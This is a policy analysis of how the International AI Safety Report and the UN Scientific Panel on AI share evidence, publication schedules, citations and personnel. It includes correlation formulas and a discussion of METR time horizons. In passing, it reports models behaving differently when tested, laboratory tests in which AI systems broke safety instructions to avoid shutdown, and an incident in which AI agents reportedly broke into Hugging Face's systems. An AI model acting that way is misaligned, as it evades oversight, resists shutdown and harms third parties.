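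The idea also changed slightly between the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. The Safety Report warns against both acting too early and waiting too long. The UN Panel clearly states the danger of waiting, but about acting early it says only that decisions made now would have "insufficient scientific grounding". A minister could easily read this version as an argument for moving fast.

Tucker and colleagues also worry that the Preliminary Report could push governments into reckless interventions by presenting existing rules as unfit for the most advanced models. Their example of such an intervention is a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

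### Influence without a formal link

The Safety Report may not need an agreement to influence the UN. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a 2006 analysis of the economic impacts of climate change commissioned by the UK government. The review attracted wide attention, and the UN used it in its work without any formal coordination. They say this made both the review and the UN's reports more credible and influential.

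The Stern Review is a fairly close parallel to the Safety Report, since the UK government commissioned both outside the UN. But the Stern Review was published only once, so UN bodies did not have to decide every year how to treat a new edition. It also covered one part of a subject that the IPCC had long been assessing. The UN Panel has no such body of earlier work to compare with the Safety Report.

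The Stern Review is only one success, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Pouget and colleagues chose it because it had influence, and outside reports that the UN ignored are harder to remember. They do require that the outside report be good and relevant. The Safety Report seems to have met that condition so far, since the UN Panel cited the 2026 edition within five months of its publication.

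Informal influence is less satisfactory for readers because nobody has to state which findings the UN Panel adopted unchanged, which it checked, and which it considered but left out.

### Relying too heavily on one source

According to the two-track proposal, governments left out of the narrower report might reject a UN report based on it. This risk could apply to many countries, because more than 160 UN member states, including the United States, have no nominee on the Safety Report's current Expert Advisory Panel.

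Seven citations among more than 380 references are too few to show that the UN Panel's report depends on the Safety Report. But the Safety Report plays a larger role than this count suggests, because its concept of the evidence dilemma is central to what the Panel tells governments.

Even a single citation can cause trouble when a claim is politically sensitive. A government that opposed stricter rules for AI companies might dispute the Preliminary Report's claim that safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. It could point out that the only source in that passage is a report with a UK secretariat, whose chair also co-chairs the UN Panel. That would not make the claim wrong, but a second source would make it harder to dismiss. The Panel could have used Anthropic's publications, which it cites elsewhere when it notes that developers set their own risk thresholds without external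 verification.

The Panel's claim about governance instruments is easier to defend because its members compiled their own inventory of instruments used by companies, national governments and international bodies. They have also named the effectiveness of these instruments as a possible subject for a thematic brief. Tucker and colleagues still think this part of the report should have built on rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. The Panel can answer that criticism from its own research, without having to defend someone else's.

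The UN can still draw on a good outside report. Pouget and colleagues hoped the independent report would be so convincing and fair that any reasonable UN process would give it great weight. They wanted the UN to consider it alongside other perspectives from around the world.

Adding citations helps only if they lead to different evidence. Besides the material from developers that Tucker and colleagues criticise, the UN Panel relies heavily on Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI. Three of the six figures in the Preliminary Report use its data. If the Safety Report uses the same data, people who read both reports will see the same evidence twice.

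### Counting the same evidence twice

A minister will have more confidence in a conclusion that two international reports share. How much more is justified depends on whether both reports could be wrong for the same reason. If both rely on one study, such as research by the testing organisation METR on how long a task AI agents can complete, any error in that study will affect both, so their agreement doesn't count as two separate confirmations.

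A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* reports each estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the estimates tend to miss. The errors of any two reports have a correlation of *r*. At a correlation of 0, one report's error gives no clue to the other's, while at 1 the two always err together. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

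σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *k* fully independent reports would have a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the *n* actual ones:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The same reasoning applies to individual experts, because people who trained together or read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes.

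For two reports with a correlation of 0.8, *k* is 2/1.8, or about 1.1, so the second report adds only about a tenth as much as an independent one would. If each report has a typical error of 10 percentage points, averaging two independent reports would reduce the error to about 7 points, but averaging two with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it only to about 9.5.

| Correlation *r* | Effective number: 2 reports | 3 reports | 10 reports |
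|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Extra reports add little when the correlation is high. As the number of reports grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.8, any number of reports would be worth less than 1.25 independent ones.

The figure of 0.8 is an illustration, not a measurement of the two AI reports. Measuring this would be difficult because many of their findings are judgements in words. Counting shared references would not be enough, because two teams can read the same study and only one of them may notice a flaw. They can also read different studies that share a flaw. The Preliminary Report describes two ways that tests of AI could give different studies the same flaw. Models can memorise the published answers to a test, in which case every study that uses the test may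 overstate their ability. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

Borrowing in both directions would also make agreement between the two bodies look more independent than it is. For example, the next Safety Report could cite the UN Panel to show that the evidence dilemma has international support, even though the Panel took the idea from the Safety Report.

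Something similar has already happened on a small scale in the Preliminary Report's reference list, where the METR study appears once as a web article and once as a conference paper, and the same OECD report on education has three entries. The members probably wrote their sections separately and combined the references afterwards. Anyone who judged the amount of evidence by the length of the list would overestimate it.

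### When to do the work twice

The formula also helps to separate wasteful duplication from a useful check. With two reports, the second adds (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) of an independent report, which is 0.11 when the correlation *r* is 0.8 and 0.67 when it is 0.2. Since the second team's work may cost about the same in both cases, it is worth paying for mainly when the team does something different, such as reading research in other languages or reanalysing the original data.

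The UN Panel has an advantage here because its members come from every region, and findings can differ between countries. Its section on jobs includes American data, in which workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, and Danish data, which showed effects close to zero. Using both makes governments less likely to mistake a local result for a general one.

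When anyone can look up a fact, such as the Olympiad result, the UN Panel can check it once and cite it without a second investigation. Separate work is more justified when a finding depends on judgement and could lead to costly decisions. One example is whether AI will help non-state groups create dangerous biological agents. The Panel cites studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise required, but considers the actual extent of the risk poorly understood.

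If the Panel and the Safety Report's team assessed that evidence separately and reached similar conclusions, governments would have good reason to be more confident in them. If the two groups disagreed, governments would know the question was still open.

The formula assumes that the reports are equally accurate. A careless second report can make a minister's estimate worse, even if it is fully independent of the first. Suppose the first report has a typical error of 10 points and the second has a typical error of 20. A simple average of the two would have a typical error of about 11, so the minister would do better to use the first report alone.

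The Panel's members cannot reinvestigate every finding to a high standard. They could choose a few contested findings each year to review thoroughly themselves, and cite the Safety Report for the others.

### Source lists, labels and separate reviewers

The two teams could publish a shared list of the sources behind their main findings, so that readers can see where the evidence overlaps and allow for it. Each source would appear once, with the claims it supports in each report and a note of who produced the evidence. The list would bring together the two entries for the METR study and show how many claims depend on material from AI developers. It would also partly address the criticism from Tucker and colleagues, who want the UN Panel to explain how it takes into account where its evidence comes from.

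If the teams used a shared list to find their sources, both would miss the same research. They would do better to search separately and combine their lists when the drafts are nearly finished.

The UN Panel could also add a short label to each claim it takes from the Safety Report, showing whether its members adopted the claim as it stood, checked it against the original studies, or reached the same conclusion through their own review. These labels should also appear in the executive summary, since many officials will read nothing else. References should include a chapter or page, because a reader who wants to check the claim about developers' goodwill now has to search the whole Safety Report.

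The Panel should also repeat what the Safety Report says about the strength of the evidence. Otherwise, a finding that is tentative in the Safety Report could appear as settled fact in the Panel's report.

The two bodies should use different reviewers for the claims they share. Someone who wrote or reviewed a passage in the Safety Report is poorly placed to judge whether the UN Panel should adopt it. Tucker and colleagues recommend that Panel members step aside when they have a conflict of interest. The Panel could extend this rule to such cases and ask outside experts to review the passage.

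Complete separation between the two reports is unrealistic. So many experts contribute to the Safety Report that few others know the most capable models well. Even reviewers with no connection to either body will have read much of the same research. The Panel should therefore use its most independent reviewers for claims where the Safety Report is its only source.

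## Publication dates and updates between editions

A finding that the UN Panel takes from the Safety Report is some months old when the Panel publishes it. How old it is depends partly on the two reports' publication schedules, which are tied to different series of meetings.

### The two calendars

The Safety Report is timed to the AI summits. Its interim version came out in the same month as the Seoul summit, and its first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit. The report's Office of the Chair released the second edition on 3 February 2026 to inform the summit in India later that month. The UN Panel times its reports for the Global Dialogue.

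| Date | Safety Report and AI summits | UN Panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | |
| May 2024 | Interim version; Seoul summit | |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition, before the Paris summit in February | |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and risk implications | |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management | |
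| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition, before the summit in India | |
| 3 March 2026 | | First meeting of the UN Panel |
| 1 July 2026 | | Preliminary Report |
| 6 and 7 July 2026 | | First Global Dialogue, Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | | First thematic brief |
| May 2027 | | Second Global Dialogue, New York |
| 21 and 22 June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | |
| 2027, no month given | | Comprehensive report |

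Key Updates are short papers that the Safety Report's team publishes between editions. The team published two after the January 2025 edition, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). Both came out in the autumn, so readers got nothing new for more than eight months, then two updates and a full edition within 16 weeks. No Key Update to the 2026 edition appears to have come out by early October 2026, although one would not yet be late by last year's pattern.

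Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) gives May 2027 as the date of the second Global Dialogue. The United Nations says the Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, so the comprehensive report will probably be ready by then. That would give the members about ten months to prepare it, compared with the four months between their first meeting and the Preliminary Report.

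The AI summit has moved from February to June, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. If the Safety Report's team again publishes just before the summit, its third edition will appear about 16 months after the second and a few weeks after the UN report, too late for that report to draw on it. If the team publishes in February again, the edition will be more than four months old when ministers meet in Geneva. No date for a third edition appears to be public.

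### Evidence cut-off dates

A report's evidence cut-off date, after which the writers no longer consider new research, is a better guide to its age than its publication date. The writing period for the first full edition of the Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. During those weeks, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note about these results at the front of the report.

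Eight weeks between cut-off and publication is short for an international assessment. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change came out on 9 August, more than six months after its 31 January cut-off, following further review and government approval.

If the 2026 Safety Report kept to the eight-week interval, its evidence ends in early December 2025. The United Nations' Preliminary Report promises "the best available evidence at the time of publication", and its sources run to at least May 2026, including an article from that month by Mozilla's developers on using an AI model to find security flaws in Firefox. The two reports' evidence may therefore end almost six months apart, although the reports were published less than five months apart.

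Readers can easily miss that the two reports' figures date from different times. The International AI Safety Report says at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, while the UN Panel's Preliminary Report says over a billion people use conversational AI. Both can be correct, because each figure is a minimum and the UN Panel's is more recent. The Standard's article *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, which covers a presentation of the Safety Report at a Kenyan university, gives the 700 million as a current figure. Journalists would be less likely to omit the date if the Safety Report gave it next to the number.

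### The study behind the doubling time

AI capabilities are changing quickly. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report cites a study by METR, a testing organisation, in which the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

"Length" here means the time a skilled person needs, and a model may finish the same task much faster. In the original study of March 2025, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from a few seconds to many hours. Its researchers timed experts on the tasks and had AI agents attempt them. For each model they then fitted a curve to the results:

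*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*P* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. Plotting the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates gives the horizon's doubling time.

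A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which equals *h* × 4^(−1/*β*) on the same curve. This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1, and about a tenth if *β* is 0.6.

The success rate a report requires can affect its figures more than its publication date does. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts 320 minutes, about ten times as long. The most likely explanation is that the Safety Report uses a stricter standard of success. Even if these task lengths doubled every four months, the two figures would have to be more than a year apart for dates alone to explain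 the difference.

The study has other limits. Its tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, whereas much office work has neither. How long the humans took depends on whom METR hired and how well they knew the material. The doubling time also varies with the period. A chart in the Preliminary Report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since then. *Time Horizon 1.1* put it at 89 days since 2024, which is below the UN Panel's range. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in May that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

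METR's tasks have since become too short to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons. It also said its June figures were not robust. The trend the UN Panel published in July was therefore already difficult to extend, and unless METR adds longer tasks, the comprehensive report may only be able to give a minimum horizon for the best models.

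### What a gap costs

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows over a gap of *g* months by a factor of

2^(*g*/*d*)

The 2026 Safety Report and the Preliminary Report came out 148 days, or about 4.9 months, apart. With the UN Panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the task length would have grown by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.3 over that period. A correct figure of one hour in February would have risen by July to about an hour and 35 minutes at the slower rate, and to almost two hours and 20 minutes at the faster one.

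| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 148 days | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (top of the UN Panel's range) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 4.6 months (since October 2024) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 months (bottom of the UN Panel's range) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 89 days (METR, January 2026) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 17 |

The actual change may have been larger. METR's figures rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in January to at least 16 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview in May, at least a threefold increase. Both figures have wide margins of error, and a single strong model can temporarily put progress ahead of the trend.

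Rates of change usually stay accurate longer than levels. The Preliminary Report also uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of about 40 tests into one scale. The chart shows the best score rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best models had improved in the meantime, but the rate was almost the same. If a report gives both a dated level and a rate, an official can roughly update the level months later.

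Evidence on most of the UN Panel's subjects goes out of date slowly. A study of Danish employment is almost as useful in July as it was in February, and so is evidence on how teachers use AI. A gap between publication dates matters mainly for the chapters on capabilities, cyberattacks and control of AI agents, where the two reports overlap most.

### Short updates

In July, the UN Panel's plans for thematic briefs included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief instead covered an incident between 11 and 13 July in which, according to OpenAI's technical report, a group of OpenAI's AI agents likely broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Global Dialogue had closed on 7 July, so without briefs the Panel might have had no formal occasion to assess the incident until the next Dialogue, in May 2027.

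The brief came out on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack and less than four weeks after OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their investigations. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings. Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

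The brief is a good use of a short update because the strength of the evidence had changed. In July, the Preliminary Report described laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. By September, the Panel could add an incident outside the laboratory. The United Nations says the brief separates what the incident shows from possible future developments and does not predict a severe loss of control.

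Publishing quickly also has disadvantages. The Panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version, timed for the week when world leaders met in New York. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that journalists at an event that day asked members about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Bengio answered by distinguishing what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. A body that publishes during a public argument will often have to make this distinction, and with less time for review than it has for an annual report.

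The Safety Report also has a whole chapter on loss of control. An official who relies on the February edition for this subject will not learn about the Hugging Face incident there, and has little reason to look for an update on the UN Panel's website. The Safety Report's team could easily solve this by linking to the brief from the chapter. It could still write a Key Update if it had something to add or disagreed with the Panel.

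### The IPCC and the global stocktake

In climate policy, for example, assessments and meetings run on different schedules. The IPCC's assessment cycles usually last five to seven years. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, which uses the IPCC's reports as a main source of evidence.

The first stocktake ended in December 2023, nine months after the IPCC published its latest synthesis report. By then, the volume on physical science was more than two years old, and its evidence was almost three years old. The second stocktake is due in 2028, but the IPCC plans its next synthesis report for late 2029. At several IPCC sessions in 2024 and 2025, governments argued about whether the main volumes should be ready in time for the second stocktake. Small island states and the European Union wanted them by 2028. India, Saudi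 Arabia and others objected, partly because a faster schedule would leave researchers and reviewers in developing countries too little time.

The AI bodies can coordinate their publication dates more easily. The Safety Report has come out about once a year so far, the UN Panel has a mandate to report every year, and neither has to wait for governments to approve its text. If both keep publishing yearly, they only have to settle the interval between the two reports, whereas cycles of five and six years will fall out of step even if they start well aligned. The risk is that the Safety Report's timing depends on a summit whose date each host can move.

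Climate scientists have also filled the gaps between full IPCC assessments in two ways. In 2018, in the middle of its cycle, the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which the 2015 Paris conference had requested. Since 2023, a group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has updated the main climate indicators every year, using methods close to the IPCC's. Regular updates of this kind would suit the time horizon and similar measures, because when the method stays the same, any change in the results reflects a change in the world.

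### Three ways to set the dates

The two AI bodies could publish on the same day, publish in a fixed order with the Safety Report first, or keep independent dates and issue short updates in between. One way to compare these is to ask how long ago the most recent report came out, for a reader who looks on a random day. If both appear yearly and the second follows the first by *g* months, the average is

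(*g*² + (12 − *g*)²) / 24

For simultaneous publication, *g* is 0 and the average is 6 months. A 3-month interval lowers the average to 3.75 months, and an even 6-month interval gives the minimum of 3 months. The 4.9-month interval in 2026 came close to this by accident. The formula applies only to subjects that both reports cover and leaves out the time between cut-off and publication.

| Arrangement | Average months since the latest report | What the UN Panel can use | Main danger |
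|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 6 | Drafts of the new Safety Report | One delay holds up both reports |
| Safety Report first, by 3 months | 3.75 | The new edition | The UN Panel waits for a late edition |
| Independent dates, with updates | 3 to 6, or less where an update covers the subject | Whatever is out | Neither body covers an important change |

Publishing both reports at the same time would give governments the findings together and make the numbers easier to compare, provided the two teams also agreed on a cut-off date. But the UN Panel could then use the Safety Report only by seeing unfinished drafts, which would make its judgements less independent. The reports are also written for meetings in different months, so at least one set of ministers would get an older text.

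Always publishing the Safety Report first has a clearer benefit, since the Panel could check and cite a finished edition. In 2026 the Safety Report came out a month before the Panel first met, and the Panel cited it. But if this order becomes a commitment, a delay in the Safety Report would force the Panel to either miss the Global Dialogue or leave a gap in its report. The two-track proposal warned of the reverse, that delays at the UN could hold up the independent report.

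Independent publication dates, with short updates between editions, are the safest arrangement and close to the current one. The Panel can get most of the benefit of a fixed publication order by setting a cut-off date and using whatever the Safety Report's team has published by then, whether a full edition or a Key Update. The team would know the date in advance and could aim for it, but neither group would have to wait for the other. Each update should also list the statements it replaces from the last edition.

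For 2027, this would favour publishing the third edition of the Safety Report, if there is one, in February. The UN Panel could then use it for the Dialogue in May, and the Safety Report's team could publish a Key Update for the Geneva summit in June. Swissinfo reports that members of every group in the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament want the summit to centre on extreme risks, while the government's stated emphasis is on innovation and trustworthy development. If the summit does centre on extreme risks, ministers will need recent evidence on the subjects where evidence goes out of date fastest.

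Moving the whole edition to June would give those ministers a newer report but leave the UN Panel with the one from February 2026. By May 2027 that edition will be about 15 months old. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling at the rates the Panel cites, it would by then be 4 to 13 times what it was when the edition came out.

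## Shared people, joint meetings and joint papers

Each team can learn from the other's publication dates when something new will appear. People who know both drafts can pass on much more, such as which studies the other team rejected and why. The table lists six kinds of link between assessment bodies, roughly from the loosest to the closest.

| Link | What it passes on | What it puts at risk | Position in October 2026 |
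|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Early news of plans and topics | Frank discussion in private meetings | The UN Panel's resolution provides for none |
| Shared adviser | Comments informed by the other body's work | Separate review of the same claim | Three UN Panel members advised on the 2026 Safety Report |
| Shared author | The reasoning behind a finding | Separate judgement of the evidence | One UN Panel member wrote for earlier editions |
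| Shared chair | Priorities, and knowledge of both drafts | Independent checking, and both reputations at once | Yoshua Bengio |
| Joint event | Explanations for officials and journalists | Clarity about which body found what | Separate launches in 2026 |
| Joint paper | One text on a shared subject | Two separate readings of the evidence | No joint publication so far |

### Observers and advisers

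An observer attends another body's meetings without a vote. IPBES, the biodiversity body, invites the chair of the IPCC to observe sessions of its expert panel. The IPCC can then learn about planned work, for example on forests and carbon, before writing begins. The drawbacks are small, though scientists may speak less freely in front of an outsider who could repeat a half-formed view.

The UN General Assembly gave nobody a seat of this kind on the UN Panel. Members may consult outside experts informally, so they could invite a lead writer of the Safety Report to discuss a particular topic, but they would have to make a new invitation each time.

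The UN already has a regular link to the Safety Report through a seat on its Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government lists Amandeep Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, as the UN representative. Gill has held this role since the interim version of 2024. According to the United Nations, he also coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, so he can comment on a Safety Report draft and run the office that organises the UN Panel's work.

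This arrangement works for sharing dates and topics. It is less suitable for scientific checking, since Gill is not a member of the UN Panel and his secretariat does not direct its research. He also has no recognised way to pass on what he learns from a draft to the Panel's 40 members. The UN could solve this by giving the seat to a Panel member who has never worked on the Safety Report. That person could read the draft as a scientist and, if the Safety Report's team agreed, tell the other members what to expect.

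### How many people have worked for both

Both bodies publish their members' names, so the overlap is easy to count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has 92 names in its author list, which includes advisers and government nominees as well as writers. Four of them are also among the 40 people listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. That is 10% of the UN Panel and about 4% of the Safety Report's list. Including earlier editions of the Safety Report brings the overlap to five people.

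| UN Panel member | Interim version, 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Canada | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Balaraman Ravindran, India | India's nominee | India's nominee | India's nominee |
| Teresa Ludermir, Brazil | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Bernhard Schölkopf, Germany | None | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Hoda Heidari, Iran | Writer | Writer | None |

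Most of these roles gave people little control over the text, since advisers and nominees only comment on drafts. Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the only UN Panel member besides Bengio who has belonged to the Safety Report's writing group. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists her among the writers, and the UK government lists her again for the January 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues thank about 70 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, none of whom is on the UN Panel.

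The four people did this work before joining the UN Panel, whose members began their terms nine days after the 2026 edition came out. Whether the two bodies will share advisers at the same time depends on who stays for a third edition.

Ravindran's position is unusual because he serves on the UN Panel in a personal capacity but holds India's seat on the other body. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* introduces him as an Indian expert, and some governments may well take his views on the UN Panel for India's. He can avoid some of this confusion by saying which role he is speaking in.

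The two bodies are also connected through institutions and citations. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, and Mila credits several people from its community with contributing to the UN Panel's Preliminary Report. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of the Safety Report, and each employs a UN Panel member. The Preliminary Report cites a 2021 paper on causal learning by Schölkopf, Bengio and others, and a 2026 paper on human oversight of AI that Qinghua Lu, a UN Panel member, wrote with Liming Zhu, a contributor to the 2026 Safety Report. Connections like these are normal in a small field and would exist even if nobody had worked for both bodies.

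The existing overlap does little to make the Safety Report more representative, because the four UN Panel members who worked on the 2026 edition all come from countries that already have nominees on the report's Expert Advisory Panel. There are 29 such countries, and 22 of the UN Panel's 40 members come from them. Another five members come from EU countries that are represented only by the EU's nominee. The remaining 13 come from countries with no nominee, such as Ethiopia, Pakistan, South Africa, Uganda and the United States.

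If the Safety Report's team wants another adviser from the UN Panel, it would learn most from this last group. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda. Vukosi Marivate, a South African data scientist, co-founded Masakhane, a research network for African languages. Either could point to gaps that experts from countries already represented might miss, such as safeguards that fail in languages with little training data.

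### Bengio's two positions

Bengio was advising the UN long before he became co-chair of the UN Panel. When the UK commissioned the Safety Report in November 2023, he already belonged to the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the Panel.

In the foreword to the second edition of the Safety Report, Bengio wrote that he and his team had narrowed the report to emerging risks, partly so that it "complements other efforts", including the UN Panel. The team dropped several subjects it had covered in 2025, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. This is the clearest case so far of one body changing its scope to accommodate the other, and it didn't depend on a shared chair, since the team made the change before the UN Panel had any members.

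Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, describes its work as a "rigorous, shared scientific foundation" in a statement published by the UN. The UN's biography of him covers his professorship, his Turing Award, Mila and LawZero, a non-profit he set up to develop safer AI, but leaves out the Safety Report. A government official who reads it would not learn that one of the Panel's two co-chairs is also responsible for the other main assessment of AI. The UN could add this in one sentence.

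The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine was worried about conflicts of interest involving the Russian member, a manager at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The UK, which hosts the Safety Report, urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. A rule about people who work on both reports would belong in those procedures.

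Outside the UN, Tucker and colleagues have remarked that the Preliminary Report's emphasis matches prominent members' research interests. The remark applies directly to Bengio, who had led two full editions of a report on frontier AI. This match does not prove that he caused the emphasis, because the other 39 members agreed to the text.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

The UN Panel's disclosure rule should cover Bengio's work on the Safety Report, since chairing another assessment is a professional interest in the ordinary sense. But the resolution does not name anyone to examine the disclosures or set out when a member must step aside.

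The limit of two members per affiliation does not apply either. The Secretary-General evidently did not count the Safety Report as an affiliation, since he recommended five people who had worked on it. Bengio can also chair the Safety Report, whose secretariat the UK provides, and keep his promise to take no instructions from governments, as long as the UK government does not tell him what to do at the UN.

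These rules deal mainly with divided loyalties and private gain. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which governments adopted in 2011, distinguishes such conflicts from bias, meaning a strongly held view. It addresses bias by balancing the views on a team. Much of the problem with Bengio's double role is bias, because anyone responsible for a report may find it hard to see its mistakes. His tie to LawZero is a more conventional professional interest, because LawZero develops a particular approach to AI safety and both reports assess how well such approaches work.

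### The case for a shared chair, and the case against

A shared chair can notice before publication that two drafts give different figures for the same thing, and can tell each team what the other has covered and which experts to ask. Bengio had also taken three reports from commission to publication, counting the interim version, and this experience may help explain how the UN Panel finished its first report in about three months.

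Bengio's presence did not keep the two reports consistent, though. The UN Panel adopted the International AI Safety Report's evidence dilemma but largely left out the warning against acting too early. Perhaps Bengio did not notice, thought the difference too small to matter, or could not persuade the others. Governments should not treat his role in both reports as a guarantee that they will agree.

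The danger is that two checks become one. Suppose each body, working alone, catches a certain kind of error with probability *p*. Both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)². Now suppose that in a share *c* of cases the same person's judgement settles the matter in both. The chance that the error gets through is then

*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 80%, two separate bodies let 4% of the errors through. If one person decides a quarter of the cases for both, the figure doubles to 8%, and if he decides all of them, it is 20%, the same as for a single body. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that how often he decides for both matters more than the fact that he holds both posts.

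Bengio is only one of the UN Panel's 40 members, so *c* should be small if the others are willing to disagree with him. They may be least willing to do so on advanced AI, because he is one of the best-known researchers in the world on that subject and some of them specialise in fields such as children's rights or space radiation.

Political risk is also a consideration, because a government that wanted to discredit both reports would need to attack only one person.

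Older assessments have had shared leaders too. Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist, chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002 while co-chairing the panel that assessed the science for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He lost the IPCC post in 2002, when the United States supported another candidate, but the ozone assessments carried on. His power was limited in both roles because he shared the leadership of the ozone panel with other scientists, and governments approved the IPCC's summaries line by line, which they do not do for the Safety Report.

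Most of the benefit comes from having someone who knows both drafts, and an adviser with no control over either text could provide that. If Bengio keeps both posts, the simplest protection is for him to hand the chair to Ressa or a vice-chair whenever the UN Panel decides whether to accept a finding from the Safety Report. He could still answer questions about the evidence, since he is one of the members who know it best, but others should write and approve the passage on that finding.

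### Joint events

The two bodies could also appear together in public, which is easier than writing together because nobody has to agree on a text. In 2026, Bengio presented both reports on separate occasions. At the summit in India on 20 February, he opened a session on the Safety Report. Participants included Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch. Alondra Nelson and Lee Tiedrich, both senior advisers to the report, were also there. On 1 July, Bengio and Ressa joined António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, by video to introduce the Preliminary Report.

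Journalists who followed both events could reasonably have wondered which body he was speaking for. At a joint event, Stephen Clare or Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the 2026 edition, could instead present the Safety Report's findings, and Ressa could present the UN Panel's. Officials could then ask them directly about any difference between the two sets of findings.

The co-chairs of the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, could invite the Safety Report's team to a thematic discussion without a new decision by the General Assembly. Under the resolution, the programme includes such discussions as well as the presentation of the UN Panel's report, and the co-chairs choose the main topics. The AI summit in Geneva a month later is another opportunity.

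Organisers of joint events often want to show unity, and speakers may play down their differences to be polite. A session on one disputed question, such as how much AI helps novices build biological weapons, would be more useful than two general presentations.

### The 2005 report on ozone and climate

A joint paper is the closest link between assessment bodies, but they have rarely attempted one. The best early example came from a conflict between two environmental treaties. Governments were phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, and manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but most are powerful greenhouse gases, so using them to comply with the Montreal Protocol worked against the climate treaty.

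Neither treaty's scientific advisers could deal with this alone. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel knew about refrigerators, insulating foams and the available substitutes, while the IPCC knew how much each gas would warm the climate. In 2002, governments meeting under both treaties asked the two bodies for a joint report, published in 2005 as *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System*.

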